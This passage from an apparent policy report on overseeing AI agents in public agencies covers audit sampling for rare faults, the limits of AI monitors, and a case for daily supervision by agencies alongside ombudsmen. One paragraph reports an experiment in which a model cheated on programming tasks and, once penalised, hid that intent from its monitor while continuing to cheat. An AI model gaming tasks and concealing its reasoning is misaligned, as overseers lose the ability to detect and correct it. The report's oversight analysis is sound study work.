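The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *r*, the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r*. The last column below is based on an assumed review time of five minutes per action.

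| How often the fault occurs | Actions to draw | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

An audit office can realistically check a sample of 3,000 actions. If the auditors find no instance of a fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one action in 1,000. At an agency whose agents take ten million actions a year, the fault could still affect almost 10,000 of them and cause serious harm.

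When faults are rare, auditors need an unmanageably large sample to find one. Suppose an agent had carried out the 985 unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments among 27 million actions. Auditors would have to draw about 82,000 actions to be 95 per cent sure of including one of the cancellations. If they sorted the actions by type and drew only from the cancellations, they would need just one, because every cancellation was unlawful.

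That sample would be enough for a reviewer who asked whether anyone had exercised the discretion. Services Australia's reviewers looked only at excuses and missed the fault. The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half of the faulty actions they read, the sample has to be twice as large, and no sample is large enough if they are asking the wrong question.

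Faults that cluster in a few cases cause a different problem. A reviewer often has to read the whole case to judge one action, so auditors will be tempted to draw a few cases and check every action in them. If each case has 50 actions, 60 cases contain the required 3,000. But if the faults are all in one case out of 1,000, perhaps those with a document in a particular language, 60 cases have only a 6 per cent chance of including a faulty one. The auditors would need about 3,000 cases, or 150,000 actions. Sampling single actions at random avoids this, but it can miss faults that only appear when several actions are read together, such as an agent reading a medical file for a good reason and later using it to assess a debt.

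The Medicare breach was an extreme case. If it was the only one of its kind among the runs OpenAI reviewed, a reviewer sampling runs at random would have had to check 95 per cent of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

### Software that reads the records

People could not have read billions of runs, so OpenAI must have used software for at least the first selection. OpenAI found the breach within eight weeks, which shows that a search on this scale can turn up a rare incident, but not how many others it missed.

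Experiments show more clearly how AI can monitor agents. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI used one language model to check whether another was cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning as well as its actions. When the researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed its intention to cheat, it learned to hide that intention and often kept cheating. An agency that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should therefore ask the supplier whether it trained the model in this way. Cheating is also fairly easy to establish in programming, while an unfair reading of a claimant's letter is harder to define.

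Even an accurate monitor would leave people with many flags to check. If 1,000 of a million actions were faulty, a monitor that flagged 90 per cent of the faulty actions and 1 per cent of the others would flag 900 faulty actions and 9,990 sound ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. Reading those 10,890 actions would still be far easier than reading a million.

The 100 faults the monitor missed would be spread over almost 990,000 unflagged actions, or about one in 10,000. Finding even one would take a random sample of about 30,000. It takes less work to plant known faults in a copy of the records and count how many the monitor finds, but this tests only the kinds of fault somebody has thought of.

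Ombudsmen may want monitoring tools for their own work. The European Ombudsman's *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions*, published in October 2026, covers how these institutions should use technology. An ombudsman who relies on a monitor to find faults would need to test it as carefully as an agency should test its agent. The ombudsman would also be wise to avoid a monitor built on the same model as the agent, because both may misread a letter in the same way.

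### Where the older cases are a poor guide

Some lessons from rule-based systems apply well to agents because they concern institutions. Agencies that overlooked simple programs when compiling their registers will probably overlook agents too, particularly those added as a new feature of ordinary office software. A department can delay telling the ombudsman about a fault whatever technology caused it. Comparing selection rates between groups also works for agents, since it uses only the results.

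Other inferences from these cases to AI agents are weak. Testing OxRec on a few invented offenders would have exposed its swapped formulas, because the program always gave the same answer to the same input. An agent could handle those few test cases correctly and fail on the next. One legal finding could settle every case of income averaging, but if an agent goes wrong in only some cases, someone may have to review each file, unless the fault lies in an instruction that the agent always followed.

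The complaint rate of about one in 1,000 may not apply to AI agents either. An agent that people can talk to might settle their problem at once, or it might persuade them that nothing is wrong. Either would reduce complaints to the ombudsman, but only the first would be an improvement. The median detection delay of four years is an equally uncertain guide. Better records could shorten it, but some faults could become impossible to prove if models become unavailable within a year.

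### Who should supervise agents

Schmitz and colleagues make the case for continuous supervision inside agencies. They reviewed the research on agents and public administration, then interviewed six German officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality. From the literature they derived five dimensions of oversight:

- Distributed implementation means deciding who is responsible for each part of an agent that works across departments.
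- Visibility requires a list of agents and live monitoring of what they do.
- Evaluation means testing the whole system on its real task before use, and comparing it with the way staff do the work now.
- Security covers attempts to manipulate the agent or extract data through it.
- Auditing is an outside check on whether the agency's monitoring, tests and security are good enough.

Six officials said that data protection and cybersecurity units can veto a project when it starts or changes, but that supervision generally ends once the project is approved. Some project teams reduced their plans before showing them to these units. Only one of the six knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

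Schmitz and colleagues conclude that approval at fixed moments can't keep up with agents, so the departments that use them must supervise them daily, with some central oversight. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from six officials who had all taken a course that Schmitz coordinated, and who were describing how their agencies oversee digital projects in general. The study therefore documents a weakness in existing supervision, which Schmitz and colleagues predict agents will make worse.

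Daily supervision has an advantage because only someone inside the agency can stop an agent within minutes. But it is not independent, and the employment department's own staff failed to prevent the unlawful cancellations. Staff who work with an agent every day may also come to trust it too much, a risk that Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge.

Supporters of existing bodies can point out that most of the faults in the twelve cases were legal or administrative. An ombudsman's staff know benefits law and can already demand an agency's files, and their remit covers AI agents as well as simple calculators. They lack engineers, money and, in most countries, the power to halt anything.

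A specialist regulator could employ engineers who would be too expensive for each ombudsman to hire. When one agency reported a fault in a model, the regulator could warn the others that use it, and it could compel suppliers to hand over records. But a regulator that covers only AI would have had no say over Robodebt, and engineers might not notice that a program ignores the word "may" in a law. Australia's proposed regulator would be even further from agencies' decisions, because its duties apply to the companies that develop the models.

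For AI agents that handle people's cases, the best arrangement would probably keep existing bodies in charge of judging whether agencies act lawfully, and give them the records of agents' actions from the agencies' daily supervision. A specialist regulator could run technical tests for these bodies and pass on suppliers' incident reports. If Australia creates the regulator first and does not then give ombudsmen and auditors access to the records, it will supervise the companies that sell agents more closely than the agencies that use them.
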